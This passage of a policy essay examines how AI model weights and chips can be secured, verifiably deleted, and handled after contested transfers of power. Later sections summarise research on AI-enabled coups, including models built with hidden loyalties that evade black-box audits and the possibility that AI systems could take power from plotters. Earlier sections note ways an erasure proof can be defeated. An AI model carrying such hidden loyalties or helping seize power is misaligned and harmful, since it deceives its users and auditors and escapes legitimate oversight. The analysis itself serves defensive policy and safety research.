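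The opposing case is strongest in cyber-security. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. In a recent example, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its staff investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Some signatories also profit from open models, Nvidia by selling the chips that run them, but the Hugging Face example does not depend on their motives.

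The letter defends a developer's freedom to publish its weights, but it does not argue for leaving unpublished weights easy to steal. One can consistently support open models and strict security for closed ones. Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course, in which developers release a model more openly as evidence accumulates that doing so is safe. Security teams would then also know which files to guard.

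Containment also gains only a few months and is very expensive and inconvenient, so its value depends on how people use that time. If a model finds software flaws, four months is long enough for the developer to give defenders early access and for them to patch many systems. Four months may achieve little against a model that helps design a pathogen, because vaccines and stockpiles take longer. In that case, slowing the release of open models with the same ability may be a better use of resources.

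The strictest measures make sense for the few models that exceed every published model in some dangerous capability. RAND excludes published models from its scheme because guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download is pointless. By the same reasoning, once a published model matches a closed one on the dangerous tasks, the developer could move the guards and data caps to the closed model's successor.

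## Proving that a model has been deleted

When a developer retires a model, or an authority orders a holder to destroy one, somebody has to show that the weights are gone. That can mean three things:

- *Device claim*: this machine or drive no longer stores the file.
- *Holder claim*: this company, agency or person has no copy left.
- *Global claim*: nobody anywhere has a copy.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, is thinking of the holder and global claims. A state might honestly delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival that it had. The device claim is much easier to support, and most of the available evidence goes no further:

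| Evidence | Device claim | Holder claim | Global claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a device with other data and testing it | Yes, apart from a small remainder | Only with a complete list of the holder's devices | No |
| Shredding a drive before a witness | Yes | Only with a complete list of the holder's devices | No |
| A sworn statement by the holder | Some support | Some support | No |
| Destroying the only key to encrypted weights | The file remains but nobody can read it | Yes, if nobody took an unencrypted copy | Yes, on the same condition |
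| Looking for the model in public use | No | Detects only visible use | Detects only visible use |

### Filling a device until nothing else fits

In 2010 Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, described a test for the device claim. They wanted to clear malicious software from small sensors, but the reasoning applies to any file. In its simplest form the test has three steps:

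1. The verifier generates random data as large as the device's entire writable memory and sends them to the device.
2. The device writes them over everything it was storing.
3. The verifier asks for the data back and compares them with the original.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that secretly keeps a kilobyte of its old contents has to discard a kilobyte of the random data. It has practically no chance of guessing the missing part.

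Returning all the data is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version in which the device returns only a short code. It computes the code from everything it received, using the last few bytes as the key. Because the key arrives last, the device cannot compute the code as the data come in and discard them. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds, and computing the code took another 28 with the fastest method.

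The proof is valid only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has, nobody has altered its hardware, and the device gets no outside help during the test. A hidden memory card would defeat it, and so would a second computer that stored the random data and supplied the answers. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the sensor's radio to keep it from contacting such a computer.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for isolation but gives a weaker guarantee. The verifier sends many questions and times each reply, so a distant helper's answers would arrive too late. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) gives an example with 8 kilobytes of memory and 71 timed rounds. If the verifier accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheat succeeds, the proof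 covers 90% of the memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven such protocols on three small devices and found all of them workable but none best in every setting. They note that these protocols do not aim to defeat a forensic laboratory, which might recover faint traces of overwritten data.

### Trying it on AI servers

An AI server has millions of times more storage than a sensor. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun testing whether the method still works at that size. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on the company's Substack, estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, a server unit built around Nvidia's Blackwell chips, would take about 43 minutes. This estimate is scaled up from measurements on older H200 hardware.

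Sending random data to a whole rack would take two to three hours, so the server generates the data itself. The verifier sends a short starting number, and the server uses it to compute a long series of values, each of which depends on earlier ones. The server stores these values until its memory is full. The verifier then asks for values from random places and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A server that had discarded some values to make room for model weights would have to recompute them, which takes longer than a millisecond.

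The verifier does not have to ask for everything, because model weights take up so much room:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of storage hidden)^number of questions

A one-terabyte model hidden in a server with 16 terabytes of storage takes up a sixteenth of it. A hundred random questions would have a 99.8% chance of exposing the gap.

Disks take the longest to test. The drive Amodo tested wrote quickly for about the first 12 gigabytes, then slowed to an average of 160 megabytes a second. At that speed, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. The verifier also has to test everything at the same time, because otherwise the holder could move the file to a second drive while the verifier tests the first, then move it back.

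The test can never cover all of a server's storage, because the server needs a basic operating system to run it. Samdorey hopes to keep the untested storage below one gigabyte, but about a thousand trays with a gigabyte each could together hold a terabyte model. Solid-state drives also contain spare cells that ordinary software cannot address, often around 7% of their capacity. The spare cells in 15 terabytes of drives total roughly a terabyte, which could hold a whole model if the holder has altered the drives' internal software.

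Cankaya lists such leftover capacity among the open research questions in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Another is whether a timing test run over a network can distinguish a server's own memory from its neighbour's. The difference should be measurable, because reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds and fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration. Until there is one, inspectors could unplug the cables between servers before the test.

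If an authority does not need to keep the drives, it is simpler to crush them and switch off the power, since a server's working memory soon loses its contents without electricity. An erasure proof is more useful where machines must return to service with their drives in place, or where inspectors want to repeat the check regularly.

A perfect test would still cover only the devices on the inspectors' list. Barnett points out that ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves numerous checkpoints, so even an honest developer may struggle to list every place where the weights have been.

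### Why quantum deletion does not help

Ordinary encryption doesn't stop someone from copying a file before deleting it and waiting for the key to leak. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) found a way around this using quantum states. They compare their scheme to handing someone a locked safe. If the person returns the safe unopened, they can no longer read what is inside, even if they find the key later.

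The scheme works because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. The sender stores each bit in a particle, using one of two encodings. Measuring the particle in the way that matches its encoding reveals the bit, while measuring it the other way gives a random result and destroys the encoded bit. Particles with one encoding protect the message, those with the other serve as checks, and the recipient doesn't know which are which.

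To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the way the checks require and reports the results. This destroys the information needed to read the message. A recipient who instead measured all the particles to preserve the message would get about half the checks wrong, and would have almost no chance of passing 100 checks. According to the summary in *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022), the message stays secret after a valid deletion even if the key becomes public.

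*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) suggests using the method for cloud storage, so that a quantum server could prove it had not retained a customer's data. The method cannot rule out other copies of existing model weights, because these are ordinary bits that anyone with access could have copied before somebody encoded them in particles.

A developer that encoded a new model this way would gain little more. A recipient has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and then has a file that can be copied. The guarantee therefore covers only a recipient who has never decrypted the weights. That might suit a backup stored with a third party, but not a company that uses the model every day.

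### Destroying the key instead of the file

Ordinary encryption comes closer than any other method to showing that no usable copy of a model remains anywhere, but the developer has to set it up in advance. The developer stores and moves the weights only in encrypted form and guards the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy useless at once, including stolen copies that nobody knows about.

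*MemTrust* (2026) applies the idea to the records that AI systems keep about their users. It gives each record its own key, stored in a protected part of the processor, and erases a record by destroying its key. Destroying a key is almost instant, whereas overwriting large disks takes hours. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chips that would release model weights only in encrypted form, but lists this among options that depend on solving several technical problems.

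A 32-byte key is far easier to copy than a terabyte of weights. Somebody could write it on a slip of paper, or hide it in the part of a server that an erasure proof cannot reach. Destroying the key is therefore convincing only if no single person ever had all of it. Secure hardware can keep the key inside a chip designed never to reveal it, but Cankaya expects that rival states would not trust commercial suppliers to keep out the suppliers' own governments or foreign ones.

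The alternative is to split the key among several parties. In a three-of-five scheme, any three of five trustees can rebuild the key, but two cannot. The mathematics, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that three points fix a parabola. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The five trustees receive the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The key is the value at x = 0. The first three trustees can recover it with a fixed formula:

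f(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Two trustees cannot do this, because for any key they might guess there is a parabola that passes through both their points. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, so that two shares reveal nothing at all about the key.)

To put the weights beyond use, at least three trustees have to destroy their shares, which leaves two at most. Suppose all five promise to do so, but each has an independent 10% chance of secretly keeping a copy. The key survives only if three or more cheat. Trustees can also lose their shares by accident while the model is still wanted. If the chance of that is again 10% each, the number of shares required determines which risk is larger:

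| Scheme | Key survives an order to destroy it | Key lost by accident |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% |

These rates are invented, and the figures hold only if the trustees act independently. Five officials of one ministry could all receive the same instruction to keep their shares. Choosing trustees becomes harder when two groups both claim to be the government.

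This arrangement depends on nobody having taken an unencrypted copy. If there is a 5% chance that somebody did, the chance that the model is gone is at most 95%, however carefully the trustees behave. With the three-of-five scheme, that chance is about 94% (0.95 × 0.991). A better scheme for splitting the key could add less than one percentage point, so further effort should go into preventing unencrypted copies.

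The opportunities to copy a model begin during training. A developer that encrypts a model only when it is finished has by then had many readable checkpoints. Later, whenever three trustees unlock the model to run it, some machine briefly has the complete key. Barnett notes that even tamper-proof logs would not rule out extraction through side channels, such as measurements of a chip's power use, and that a developer could do this to its own hardware far more easily than an outsider could.

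Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because deleting them afterwards cannot reassure anyone. The argument is strong for such models, since a 6% chance that the model survives may be unacceptable, but the same chance may be tolerable for a model that open-weight rivals will match within months.

### What American regulators have required

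The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models in order to deprive them of products built from improperly collected data. None of the models was dangerous in the sense that worries Barnett, but the orders set deadlines and show how an authority with legal power over a model's holder tries to get the model deleted.

The first of these orders, in 2019, concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had misrepresented how it would use information from a Facebook app. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* quotes the order, which covered the data and "any algorithms or equations" that originated in the data. The firm had already collapsed, so the order mattered mainly as a precedent.

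Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, and 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app. The company had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and submit a sworn compliance report a year later. The FTC promised to publish that report at an advocacy group's request, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

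The order let the FTC demand further records within ten days, interview willing employees and pose as a customer. It specified no technical test of whether the models had been deleted. It also allowed Everalbum to keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, as long as the company described what it had kept. A lawful copy could therefore remain even if the company complied fully.

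Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the duty to delete models an "important course correction". JOLT Digest reports that he contrasted it with earlier settlements in which Google and Facebook paid large fines but kept the algorithms they had built or improved with the data.

In 2022, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children. They agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete data they had collected from children under 13 without parental consent, and destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

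The Rite Aid order of December 2023 went further, because it also covered copies outside the company. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to pick out suspected shoplifters. It had to delete the images and, according to Law360, any models or algorithms derived from them. According to HIPAA Journal, Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own images and 60 days to identify everyone who had received images and instruct them to delete theirs. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy at the time, so the FTC's *Stipulated Order* (2023) also needed the bankruptcy court's approval.

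Telling a supplier to delete a file does not show that it did so. Rite Aid's list of recipients may also have been incomplete, since the FTC had complained that the company carried out many security assessments of its suppliers orally and kept no supporting documents. The FTC has since imposed a similar duty on the software company Avast, which in 2024 had to delete browsing data sold through a subsidiary and any algorithms derived from that data.

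These orders address the holder claim mainly through the threat of punishment. An executive who signs a false statement risks prison, and any employee who knows about a hidden copy can expose it. That gives a company with a reputation and assets a good reason to comply, but it does little to stop a determined cheat, as with sworn statements about where chips are. An honest executive may also unknowingly swear to something false if the company's records are incomplete or wrong.

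### Unlearning leaves a model behind

The FTC could in principle have let companies remove only the influence of the improper data instead of deleting their models. Researchers call this machine unlearning. It changes a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on that data.

*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of hospitals that jointly train a model for cancer treatment. If one hospital asks to have its data's influence removed, the others continue to use the adjusted model. The paper proposes cryptographic records of each step and tests of the adjusted model's performance as evidence of the removal.

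Tests of a model's answers can mislead, as an experiment on a related problem shows. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) tried to remove a single record from the working memory of a running model with 48 billion weights. When told to forget the record, the model still revealed the information in 33 of 40 cases. Blocking its access to the record prevented this in all 40. But a model can stop giving an answer while its memory still differs from that of a model that never saw the record. The two memories matched exactly, in all 80 contexts checked, only when the researchers returned to a saved state and replayed everything except the record.

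The experiment concerned temporary memory, and traces in trained weights are harder to isolate. Even perfect unlearning would create a new file and leave the old one untouched, so an authority that orders a developer to remove a dangerous ability from a model must still confirm that the developer deleted the earlier version.

### Recognising a copy after somebody finds it

If deletion was incomplete, a copy may turn up later. An investigator can identify an exact copy by its hash. If the copy has been altered, the investigator can instead calculate the correlation between its weights and the original's, position by position. The correlation is 1 for identical sets of weights and about 0 for unrelated ones. With ten million weights, chance alone produces a correlation of only about 0.0003 (1 ÷ √10,000,000), so a value of 0.9 would be overwhelming evidence of common origin.

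A thief can disguise a copy by changing the order of the model's internal units, which scrambles the comparison without affecting the model's answers. Investigators can often undo this by matching up the units first. They can also look for a fingerprint that the developer planted, such as tiny changes to the weights that differ for each authorised recipient, so that a leaked file identifies who received it. Twenty yes-or-no changes are enough to distinguish a million recipients, although two recipients who compared their files could find the differences and remove them. Mistral's chief executive said its leaked model carried a watermark, which may be how the company traced the leak to a customer's employee.

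Some fingerprints also work without access to the file. The developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then puts that question to any service it suspects of running the model. This makes it risky for a company to sell access to a model it has sworn it deleted. A company like Everalbum, whose business depends on selling what its models can do, would lose most of the benefit of keeping a forbidden copy.

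Investigators cannot run a fingerprint test on a model that is used only in private. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 20% chance that a holder kept a copy. If only one in five holders who kept a copy would use it publicly, and the test catches 90% of those, it would detect 18% of retained copies. Finding nothing would lower the authority's estimate from 20% to about 17%.

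## Stocks left after a contested transfer of power

The FTC could order Everalbum to delete its models because nobody disputed that it was the lawful regulator. After a disputed election, a coup or a civil war, chips and weights can be left with no agreed authority over them because two bodies each claim that role.

### Title, possession and control

Suppose a president loses an election, rejects the result and withdraws with part of the army to the country's second city. The president and the winner each appoint a cabinet. The country's AI assets might divide as follows:

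| Asset | Legal title | Physical possession | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the capital | The state, so both sides claim it | The winner | The winner, unless departing staff changed the passwords |
| Chips in the second city | The state, so both sides claim it | The former president | The former president |
| Chips rented abroad | A foreign cloud company | The same company | Whoever has the account's passwords, until the company blocks them |
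| Encrypted model weights | The developer or the state | Anyone with a copy | Whoever has the key |
| The register of chips | The state, so both sides claim it | Both sides, if each has a copy | Whichever side chipmakers and other countries deal with |

Operational control here means the ability to make an asset work or stop it from working. An uncontested government usually has title, possession and operational control of its machines, and rarely needs to tell them apart. After a contested transfer of power, even title is uncertain, because each side may have its own courts.

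The passwords and the register take up almost no space, but control of the chips depends on them. An administrator who changes a few passwords can lock a ministry out of a building full of chips. If the former president's staff leave with the only register, the winner no longer knows how many chips to look for. If both sides have a copy, each can quietly delete the entries for chips it has hidden.

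If the government published a hash of the register every week, anyone who later received two rival versions could compute the hash of each and see which one matched the last hash from before the split. The hash reveals nothing about where the chips are, so it is safe to publish. It would expose later tampering, but not a false entry made before the dispute began.

### Warheads, looted depots and gold in a vault

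When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left strategic nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia. Ukraine had about 1,900 warheads, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus 81. Russia claimed to be the only nuclear successor, but in July 1993 Ukraine's parliament declared that the weapons on Ukrainian territory belonged to Ukraine, partly to strengthen the country's claim to compensation.

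Ukraine had possession of the missiles, since its troops guarded the sites, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Possession could still have led to control, because Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles and Western analysts thought Ukrainian engineers might replace the launch controls within a year or two. Maintaining the warheads for decades without Russian help would have been much harder.

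Ukraine agreed in January 1994 to send the warheads to Russia. In return it received uranium reactor fuel and American money for dismantling, and that December Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, which contained assurances about Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Kazakhstan and Belarus gave theirs up on similar terms. The Russian military could check the warheads it received against its own records.

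As Muammar Gaddafi's government collapsed in Libya in 2011, fighters and looters emptied its depots, and whoever picked up a weapon could use it. The United Nations soon gave Libya's seat to the new authorities, which gave them the better legal claim to the weapons, but militias held them. UN investigators later traced Libyan arms to more than a dozen countries. Gaddafi had acquired about 20,000 portable anti-aircraft missiles, and teams working with the United States had accounted for about 5,000 of them by early 2012. The other 15,000 were unaccounted for, though some may have been lost when air strikes destroyed many depots.

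After the change of government, the new authorities also found mustard agent and artillery shells that Gaddafi had left out of his 2004 chemical weapons declaration, and reported them to the international inspectors. A new government has access to its predecessor's sites and staff, and no reason to protect the old government's secrets. The months after a transfer of power may therefore be the best time to look for undeclared chips, provided that the new government controls the places where they are.

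Venezuela's gold in London stayed in custody throughout a dispute over who could give orders about it. In 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president, while Nicolás Maduro continued to run the country. Each appointed a board for the central bank, and both boards tried to give the Bank of England instructions for about 31 tonnes of gold, worth nearly $2 billion. The UK Supreme Court held in December 2021 that British courts had to accept their own government's statement of whom it recognised. In July 2022 the High Court ruled for Guaidó's board.

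Neither Maduro, who controlled the central bank in Caracas, nor Guaidó's side, which won in court, got the gold. It was still in the vault when the Venezuelan opposition voted at the end of 2022 to dissolve Guaidó's interim government.

Compute rented abroad resembles the gold because a third party holds it. A cautious cloud company will take instructions only from the government that its own country recognises, and it can close an account in minutes. The former president's soldiers cannot seize chips in another country.

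But until the company learns of the dispute, anyone with the passwords can copy files out or start a job. Delay also matters more than it does with gold. The London litigation took over two years. If each year's new chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, after two years new chips will do about 2.6 times as much per watt as the disputed ones. By then the company will probably have rented the machines to somebody else, leaving only stored files and prepaid fees in dispute.

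Chips that need a licence from the capital, or encrypted weights whose key is held there, are more like the warheads in Ukraine. A lock gives the authority time, but the holder can use that time to break it. Baker and colleagues report several cases of individual researchers with small budgets getting around hardware security features made by leading companies, and they think the features in current AI chips are unlikely to be robust. A faction with its own engineers and physical possession of the hardware would have a good chance of doing the same.

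Ordinary AI chips have no such lock, so people who loot a data centre can use what they take, as with the weapons in a Libyan depot. Suppose looters split 2,000 H100s evenly among 50 groups. All the chips together could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, while one group with 40 chips would need a year. But each group could run two copies of a trillion-weight model. Splitting up the chips therefore makes it less likely that somebody trains a new model, but increases the number of people who can run an existing one.

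### Why a losing side keeps a reserve

Ukraine is the usual example of the danger of disarming in return for promises. The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine, and Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Whether keeping the nuclear warheads would have protected Ukraine is much disputed, because it never had full control of them. Even so, any leader who considers giving up a stock in return for assurances will know what happened to Ukraine.

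Political scientists call the difficulty a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained that two sides may fail to reach a bargain that suits both if one side will later have a reason to break it. Disarmament creates such a reason. While a faction has its weapons, the government keeps its promises partly out of fear, but once the faction gives them up, the government can arrest its leaders with little risk.

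Barbara Walter applied the argument to civil wars in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997). Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. States can keep their armies after signing an agreement, but the sides in a civil war usually have to merge or disband theirs, which leaves at least one of them defenceless. Walter found that these sides almost always fought until one side won unless an outside power guaranteed the agreement.

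A small calculation shows how much trust a surrender requires. Let *G* be the value of a settlement to the faction if the government keeps its word, *B* the value if the government betrays it after it disarms, and *K* the value of refusing the settlement and keeping the stock. The faction gains from surrendering if the probability *p* that the government keeps its word is high enough:

*p* > (*K* − *B*) ÷ (*G* − *B*)

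Suppose the faction values the settlement at 100, betrayal at −100 and holding out at 60. It should surrender only if it is more than 80% sure that the government will honour the settlement. A hidden reserve could let the faction defend itself or bargain again after a betrayal. If that raised the value of betrayal from −100 to 0, the faction would need to be only 60% sure.

A reserve can therefore make a settlement possible, and an authority may do well to allow a small one openly. If the reserve consists of chips, the authority can choose its size. A faction that kept 200 H100s out of 2,000 could run a dozen copies of a trillion-weight model, which might reassure it without posing much threat to the government. The authority can't limit a reserve of model weights in the same way, because a single copy contains the whole model.

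Weights also create a commitment problem that limits what the government will offer in a bargain. A faction that deletes its only copy cannot prove that it has done so, so the government will offer it as little as it would offer a dishonest faction. Expecting little, the faction has less reason to delete the file, which gives the government more reason to doubt it.

The experience of FARC, Colombia's largest rebel group, shows that these fears are reasonable even where an outside body is present. FARC gave nearly 9,000 weapons to a UN mission in 2017. More than 400 of its former members have since been murdered, mostly in areas where the state is weak. The government did not order the killings, but it failed to provide the protection it had promised, and some fighters who had refused to disarm could claim they had been right.

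### Amnesty, buy-back, custody and staged exchange

One way disarmament programmes deal with such fears is an *amnesty*, which protects people from prosecution if they declare what they have by a deadline. This suits chips well because the owner of smuggled H100s would otherwise be confessing to a crime by registering them, and because the serial numbers can lead investigators back to the supplier. The immunity should cover only the items the owner declares, so that hiding other chips remains an offence.

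An amnesty for weights mainly produces information. An engineer who took a copy home can come forward, name anyone else who received it and help the developer close the leak, but investigators still have only the engineer's word that no other copy exists. After a contested transfer, an amnesty from one cabinet does not bind its rival, so a cautious holder will want both cabinets to sign, or a foreign state to offer refuge if the rival wins.

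In a *buy-back*, the authority pays for what it collects. After independence, Kazakhstan's government inherited about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium, more than twenty times the IAEA's significant quantity, in a poorly guarded factory. American teams flew it out in 1994 in an operation called Project Sapphire, and the United States paid Kazakhstan in money and goods that press reports valued in the tens of millions of dollars.

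Scher and colleagues include a similar programme in their plan to gather the world's AI chips. Governments could buy chips outright, or let owners keep ownership of chips moved to a monitored site, perhaps with cheap electricity as an incentive. Governments would also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. A dishonest holder who reports working chips as broken would then have no excuse for not handing them in. Scher and colleagues expect these programmes to be most useful inside a country, for clusters of roughly 16 to 100 H100e, and less useful for reassuring other states.

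If the authority pays more than the market price, dealers will bring in chips just to sell them to it. The authority could prevent much of this by limiting the offer to chips whose serial numbers the manufacturer issued before the announcement.

Paying for model weights is close to paying a ransom for stolen data. When British police and their partners seized the LockBit ransomware gang's servers in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. Those victims had no way to check, and the gang lost nothing by keeping a copy. A government that paid for each copy would do even worse, because the seller could easily make more. It could reasonably pay once per model, but only if it would accept the deal knowing that the seller might still have the file.

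*Third-party custody* lets a faction put its weapons aside without giving them to its opponent. Under Nepal's peace agreement of 2006, the Maoist rebels locked their weapons in containers and kept the keys themselves. UN monitors watched the containers with cameras and alarms, and the army locked up an equal number of its own weapons. Either side could have taken its weapons back, but not secretly. The arrangement lasted until politicians had settled what to do with the rebel army. It left room for suspicion that the Maoists had kept some weapons back, because the monitors registered 3,475 Maoist weapons for an army that they later put at 19,602 people.

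AI chips are well suited to monitored storage. Monitors can seal the servers in a hall, count them and check that they draw no power. The faction that holds the chips keeps title and the key to the hall, and it gets the chips back if the settlement collapses. Stored chips lose value, so the faction may prefer a monitored site where it can keep using them for permitted work. Storing a drive of model weights does not restrain anyone who has another copy. Custody of the decryption key can work if every copy is encrypted, and splitting that key among several trustees would give the faction a veto over its use.

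In a *staged exchange*, each side concedes a little at a time, so neither risks everything on one step. A faction with 2,000 chips might hand over 200 each time the government releases some prisoners or passes a promised law. If the government breaks its word after the third stage, the faction still has 1,400 chips. A holder of model weights cannot give up a tenth of the model's capability at each stage.

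All four instruments depend on the holder's cooperation. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary submission would give enough assurance, because some holders will refuse and even willing states will suspect one another of hiding chips. They therefore combine it with compulsory searches, starting with the largest sites. Their timetable calls for registering clusters of 10,000 H100e or more on the first day, 1,000 by the tenth, 100 by the hundredth and 16 in the second year. A government that does not yet control its whole territory could not meet these deadlines.

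### A faction with 2,000 chips and one file

Take a defeated faction that has 2,000 undeclared H100s and one copy of a frontier model with a trillion weights. The chips can run 125 copies of the model, enough for about 12,500 conversations or automated agents at once. They can also complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 72 days. Suppose that the best open-weight models are four months behind the faction's model, and that after losing its chips the faction could still rent sixteen under a false name. The government offers a settlement and has to decide what to ask for:

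| What the faction hands over | What it can still run if it is honest | What it can still run if it secretly kept the file |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 125 copies of the frontier model | The same |
| The file | 125 copies of an open-weight model | 125 copies of the frontier model |
| The chips | One copy of the frontier model | The same |
| Both | One copy of an open-weight model | One copy of the frontier model |

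If the faction surrenders its chips, it can run only one copy of the model instead of 125, whatever it did with the file. It also can no longer train large models, unless it can rent far more than sixteen chips. Surrendering only the file sets the faction back four months if it is honest, and not at all if it isn't. If the government can get only one of the two, it should nearly always ask for the chips.

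The exception is a harm that one running copy could cause. If the model can find flaws in power station software, 100 agents may be enough, and the last two rows of the table are equally worrying unless the faction is honest. The government then has to assume that the file survives. It should focus on repairing the software and checking who rents small clusters, without relying on the faction to surrender the file.

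The faction has 2,000 chips, but the government does not know the exact number. If the faction hands over 1,800 and hides 200, it can still run twelve copies of the model, less than a tenth of the number it could run before. Sellers' records could expose the missing 200, and the government can hold back part of the payment until it has compared those records with the serial numbers of the chips it received.

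The government should also pay for the two stocks differently. At about $34,000 each, the H100's launch price, the chips would cost at most $68 million, payable on delivery. The file's advantage over open-weight models disappears within four months, so the government could pay for the file in monthly instalments over that time and stop if the model was found in use. If negotiations take three months, at most one month of that advantage remains, while the chips will be useful for years.

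Delivering the file to the government would add another holder of the model. Unless the government already has the model or needs it as evidence, the faction's technicians should instead destroy the drive in front of a witness.

### The literature on AI-enabled coups

A leftover stock could also help its holder take power back. The main work on this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They observe that plotters have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and that coups have failed because those people refused. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check.

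Davidson and colleagues identify three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or chief executive could openly deploy AI systems that obey only them. Somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve an institution. Or a few people could have exclusive access to a model that is unusually good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments require AI systems to obey the law, audit them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest models.

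*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which covers companies' internal use of AI, distinguishes deliberate coups from an unintended seizure of power, in which a government comes to depend on a company's systems for its most important operations. It also mentions that an insider or outsider could steal such a system and use it to attempt a coup. Securing model weights therefore matters for constitutional government as well as for the company's business.

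*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, hidden backdoors, insiders' instructions and cyber-attacks as ways to take over an automated army. The danger may come from foreign enemies, from the companies that build the systems or from people already in office. In the last case, a *self-coup*, a losing president refuses to leave. Unlike rebels, the plotters start with lawful possession of the state's machines and lose it only later, if at all.

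Later work has concentrated on hidden loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines one as a tendency, deliberately built into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its users or auditors. The loyalty might respond only to a password, or it might influence every task the model performs. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models whose loyalty was triggered only for users with certain views, and found that black-box tests mostly missed it.

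A new government that takes over the losing side's model should be wary of using it, because the file may be exactly what the losing side promised and still favour that side when used. The research agenda advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to get their testing tools from someone other than the supplier being tested. After a contested transfer, the simplest precaution is to wipe the servers and install a model from elsewhere.

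Most of the coup literature is argument from history and from what AI systems might soon do. No AI-enabled coup has been reported, so nobody knows how many running copies such a coup would take. The 125 copies in the example could handle as many conversations as a large ministry has staff, but that doesn't mean they could get tanks to move. The danger from a stock of that size depends mostly on how far the army and civil service already rely on automated systems that the holder could hack or command.

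One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who replaces people with AI to seize power must trust the AI, and cannot easily use people to control it. A coup might then give power to the AI systems rather than the plotter. That risk may deter a careful plotter, but it may not deter a president facing prison.

Davidson and colleagues' advice to spread access conflicts with the usual advice on protecting weights. Some of RAND's experts would cut the number of people with access to the low tens, which would make theft less likely but exclusive access more likely. Software that prevents copying would ease this conflict too, since courts, a parliament and several ministries could each use the model while the weights stayed in a few well-guarded places. Whoever guards those places could still cut off those institutions, so the institutions would need a second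 supplier or their own copy.

### The register and off switch as a prize

The same worry applies to the tools for controlling chips. A register shows where a country's compute is and who has it. If the licensing office can also disable chips, whoever seizes the office can switch off a rival's data centres and leave their own running. A president who had lost an election would therefore have a strong reason to seize it early.

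Afghanistan shows how a register can change hands. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the previous government left behind databases built with American help. One was a payroll system with roughly half a million records of soldiers and police, including their relatives' names. It had been a sensible way to stop officers from drawing wages for soldiers who did not exist. It is unclear how much the Taliban used it, but former soldiers had good reason to be afraid.

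With a register of chips, a usurper would know which universities, newspapers and opposition strongholds have their own compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that most attacks only destroy an enemy's strength, while a successful cyber-attack on an automated army can transfer that strength to the attacker. Similarly, an off switch alone can only disable chips, but a usurper who also had the power to issue licences could decide whose chips work.

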